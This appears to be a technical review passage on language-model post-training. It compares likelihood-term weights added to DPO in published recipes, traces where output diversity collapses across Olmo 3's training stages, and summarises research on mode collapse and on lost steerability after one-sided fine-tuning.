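Developers who train a model for use need a recipe that works, and they seldom test what each part does. Their reports show which losses they trust but give little evidence about why those losses work. Some developers also release checkpoints from each stage of training, so outsiders can measure how the model's behaviour changed from one stage to the next.

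### Likelihood weights in published recipes

Many recipes add a likelihood term on the chosen answers to DPO. Meta did this for its open Llama 3 models (*The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, 2024). Wang, Liu and colleagues gave the term the same weight when training Chinese models with 35 and 115 billion parameters (*Technical Report of TeleChat2, TeleChat2.5 and T1*, 2025). Other examples are a smaller model that judges other models' answers (*Atla Selene Mini*, 2025) and a study of clinical models that take images as well as text (*Prompts Without Evidence*, 2026).

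| Recipe | Likelihood weight | τ | Stated purpose of the likelihood term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 0.2 | 0.83 | Keep the formatting and stop chosen answers from becoming less probable |
| TeleChat2 and successors | 0.2 | 0.83 | "Crucial for performance" |
| Selene Mini | 1 | 0.50 | Make chosen answers more probable |
| *Prompts Without Evidence* | 1 | 0.50 | Discourage degenerate output |

Llama 3 came before the other three, but its developers took the idea from research published earlier in 2024.

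The weight of 0.2 is hard to interpret because neither the Llama 3 nor the TeleChat developers specify whether they sum or average the likelihood loss over tokens. Both used $\beta = 0.1$, so at the start of training DPO gives the gradient of the chosen answer's log-probability a weight of 0.05. A summed likelihood term would add 0.2 to that weight, four times DPO's contribution. An averaged term would add only about 0.0007 for an answer of 284 tokens, the average length in Llama 3's preference data. The same weight of 0.2 could therefore describe training that begins mostly as likelihood training or training that is almost pure DPO.

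Neither team reports a run without the likelihood term. Both also excluded certain formatting tokens from the DPO loss, such as the marker that ends an answer. These tokens appear in both the chosen and the rejected answer, so the loss pushes their probability up and down at the same time. The Llama 3 developers had seen models repeat their last words or stop abruptly. Because both teams combined the likelihood term with this exclusion, we can't tell from their results how much the term contributed.

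Selene Mini's developers tried weights of 0.5 and 1 and kept 1. Their ablations compared datasets but did not vary the loss.

*Prompts Without Evidence* uses Mixed Preference Optimization (MPO), which combines the DPO loss, a likelihood loss, and a third loss that rates each answer separately as good or bad. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) developed MPO in *Enhancing the Reasoning Ability of Multimodal Large Language Models* after finding that DPO alone could make models repeat themselves and reason poorly. In their ablation, adding a likelihood term improved each preference method they tried.

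Several later models use MPO. In *InternVL3.5*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained a family of models with it before reinforcement learning. The stated reasons for the likelihood term vary. In *Skywork R1V2* (2025), it is meant to bring the model's outputs closer to the preferred answers, and in *RiverONE* (2026), to maintain fluency and prevent reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in its training signal.

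*Visual Preference Optimization with Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes a simpler version of MPO with only the DPO and likelihood terms. The likelihood term's stated purpose is to prevent the model from collapsing during training. This version does not divide that term by the answer's length, to keep its size similar to the DPO term's.

Two other recipes describe DPO without mentioning a likelihood term. *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) uses $\beta = 0.1$ and a single epoch on more than 100,000 pairs. *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) uses $\beta = 0.5$ with summed log-probabilities. At $\beta = 0.5$, a pair loses 90% of its weight once the chosen answer's lead reaches 5.9, compared with 29 at $\beta = 0.1$. A large $\beta$ may therefore also limit likelihood displacement, because each pair soon has little effect on training.

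Developers have released usable models with quite different mixtures. But they publish the recipes that worked and rarely describe the ones they abandoned, so the published recipes can't show whether a different weight would have failed. Research sweeps, by contrast, compare several weights on the same pairs.

### Diversity through the stages of Olmo 3

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, used released checkpoints to find out when models begin to give more uniform answers. They tested 13 versions of Olmo 3 with 7 billion parameters, all descended from the same base model. The versions belong to three lines:

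- **Think** went through SFT on 2.3 million examples of step-by-step reasoning from two teacher models, then DPO on about 200,000 pairs, then reinforcement learning.
- **Instruct** started from the Think model after SFT. It had another round of SFT on 2.2 million examples from a wider range of sources, without the reasoning, then DPO on about 260,000 pairs and reinforcement learning.
- **RL-Zero** went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. It has six versions, trained with different rewards or for different lengths of time.

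Karouzos and colleagues sampled 16 answers to each prompt in 15 tasks. They measured variety of wording, differences in meaning, logical disagreement and the effective number of distinct answers. The table shows how much the differences in meaning had changed by the end of each stage, as a percentage of the base model's diversity.

| Line | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
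| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38 |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34 |
| RL-Zero | | | −7 | 93 |

The SFT figure for Instruct is a little misleading because its SFT stage started from a model with only 38% of the base model's diversity and raised this to 62%. Likelihood training thus removed most of the diversity with one dataset and restored some of it with another.

Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the training stage at which a model loses diversity depends on the composition of the data. The Think and Instruct models were trained with the same objectives in the same order, but Think lost the most diversity during SFT and Instruct during DPO. Reasoning before answering, which only the Think models do, doesn't explain the difference, because preventing it made their answers less accurate but no more diverse.

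The evidence is stronger for SFT than for DPO. Karouzos and colleagues argue that DPO removed little diversity from Think because SFT had left little to remove. But even as a share of the diversity left after SFT, DPO removed less from Think (about 11%) than from Instruct (about 37%). The two models also trained on different preference pairs, with multi-turn conversations and GPT-judged pairs added for Instruct. Training each SFT model on each set of pairs would separate the effect of the starting model from that of the data.

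The fixed order of the stages causes a similar problem. None of the 13 versions went straight from the base model to DPO, so every measurement of DPO also reflects the SFT that came before it.

The objective may still affect the final level of diversity. Think and Instruct both ended with roughly a third of the base model's diversity despite their different data, while RL-Zero kept nearly all of it. But RL-Zero also learned less, as its versions solved 50 to 61% of GSM8K problems, compared with 93% for Think and 80% for Instruct. They may have stayed diverse because they changed less.

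Some of the lost diversity consisted of wrong answers. When Karouzos and colleagues counted only correct answers, 83% of the decline remained on IFEval, 57 to 64% in mathematics and less than 10% on HumanEval, a coding test. Whether diversity fell also depends on the measure. In creative writing, Think's score for varied wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while its score for differences in meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20.

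Losing diversity among correct answers reduces the gain from majority voting, even where pass@k, the measure used in the controlled runs, stays high. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised the base model's accuracy on GSM8K by 24 points but Think's by only 0.4, because Think's answers were nearly all alike.

### Too uniform or too varied

The base model is a convenient point of comparison, but its level of diversity isn't necessarily the right one. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, compare a model with the population it is meant to imitate. They use the collision probability, which is the chance that two independent answers to the same prompt match:

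$$C(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)^2, \qquad R = \frac{C(\text{model})}{C(\text{target})}$$

A model's answers vary too little when $R$ is above 1 and too much when it is below 1. If people split 70% to 30% between two answers, their collision probability is 0.58. A model that splits 90% to 10% has $R = 1.41$, while one that splits evenly has $R = 0.86$.

Likelihood training on limited data can produce either error. Let $p$ be the target probabilities and $b$ the model's average error in them over repeated training runs. Skobelev and colleagues show that

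$$\mathbb{E}[R] - 1 = \frac{\text{variance} + \|b\|^2 + 2\,p \cdot b}{C(p)}$$

The variance between runs and the squared error can only make the model look too uniform. The last term is negative when the model gives too little probability to common answers. For a model that always splits evenly, the variance is zero, the squared error is 0.08 and the last term is −0.16, so the model is too varied overall.

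With enough data, the errors shrink. The gap between the two collision probabilities is at most $\sqrt{D_{\text{KL}}(\text{target} \,\|\, \text{model})}$, and likelihood training reduces this divergence, so a model that fits the target closely has nearly the right diversity.

Skobelev and colleagues tested this by training four small Gemma and Qwen models on answers to three large opinion surveys. Before training, three models gave answers that were too uniform, with median ratios of 1.6 to 2.9. The fourth model's ratio started closest to 1, but small amounts of training raised it as high as 2.2 on one survey. With more than about 3,000 training examples, all four models were within 10% of the right level on every survey. On programming problems, the two Qwen models' solutions were too varied at first and the two Gemma models' were too uniform, and training moved both pairs towards the diversity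 of human solutions.

These results suggest another way to read the Olmo figures. If Think learned to match its two teachers exactly, it would be as diverse as its training data but still much less diverse than the base model. The drop in diversity would then come from the narrow training data, which the likelihood loss had fit correctly.

Preference training lacks this guarantee. More data would not correct the exaggerated probabilities in the earlier example of a 70% vote, because those probabilities minimize the loss when $\beta$ is small. Skobelev and colleagues tested only likelihood training, so their experiments don't show how large this effect is in practice.

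### Defaults and steerability

A model that usually gives one kind of answer may still be able to give another when asked. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) therefore measures both a model's default, which is what it answers when the prompt favours no perspective, and its steerability, which is how well it adopts a perspective on request.

In one study, researchers used questions about everyday decisions with two reasonable answers, one for each side of a cultural value such as individualism versus collectivism. For each of six values, they trained separate copies of a model towards each side. They ran SFT on models from the GPT, Llama and Gemma families, DPO on the GPT model, and reinforcement learning from a reward model on the Llama model.

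All three methods made the models favor the trained side by default. With further training, the models also became worse at taking the other side when asked. Both effects carried over to topics absent from training and to answers in the models' own words, where the second effect took more training to appear.

This is consistent with the data causing the damage, since one-sided data caused the same kind of damage under every objective. But the experiment is poorly suited to finding a difference between likelihood and preference losses. The likelihood loss and the reference-free pair loss at $\beta = 1$ are almost identical if nearly all the probability lies on two answer options. Dierking and colleagues also warn that the amount of training is not comparable across methods.

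Much of the lost steerability came with a failure to recognise which answer matched the requested perspective. When Dierking and colleagues trained the final Llama models by likelihood to identify the matching answer for both sides, recognition and steerability rose from near zero to over 90%, while the default stayed mostly the same. The recognition and steering prompts had similar wording, so part of the recovery may be transfer between similar tasks. Even so, a second round of likelihood training with different data repaired much of the damage from the first.

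They also propose changing the objective to control the default directly. The developer chooses how often each perspective should appear, and training adds a penalty for departing from that mix. If $p$ is the mix that ordinary reward training would produce and $q$ is the chosen one, the ideal result for each perspective $s$ is

$$p^*(s) \propto p(s)^{1-w}\, q(s)^w$$

where $w$ lies between 0 and 1 and grows with the penalty. If reward training would give a 95% to 5% split and the developer wants an even one, $w = 0.5$ gives about 81% to 19%. In a preliminary test with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the method strengthened the rewarded side of one value while moving the mix on another closer to its target.
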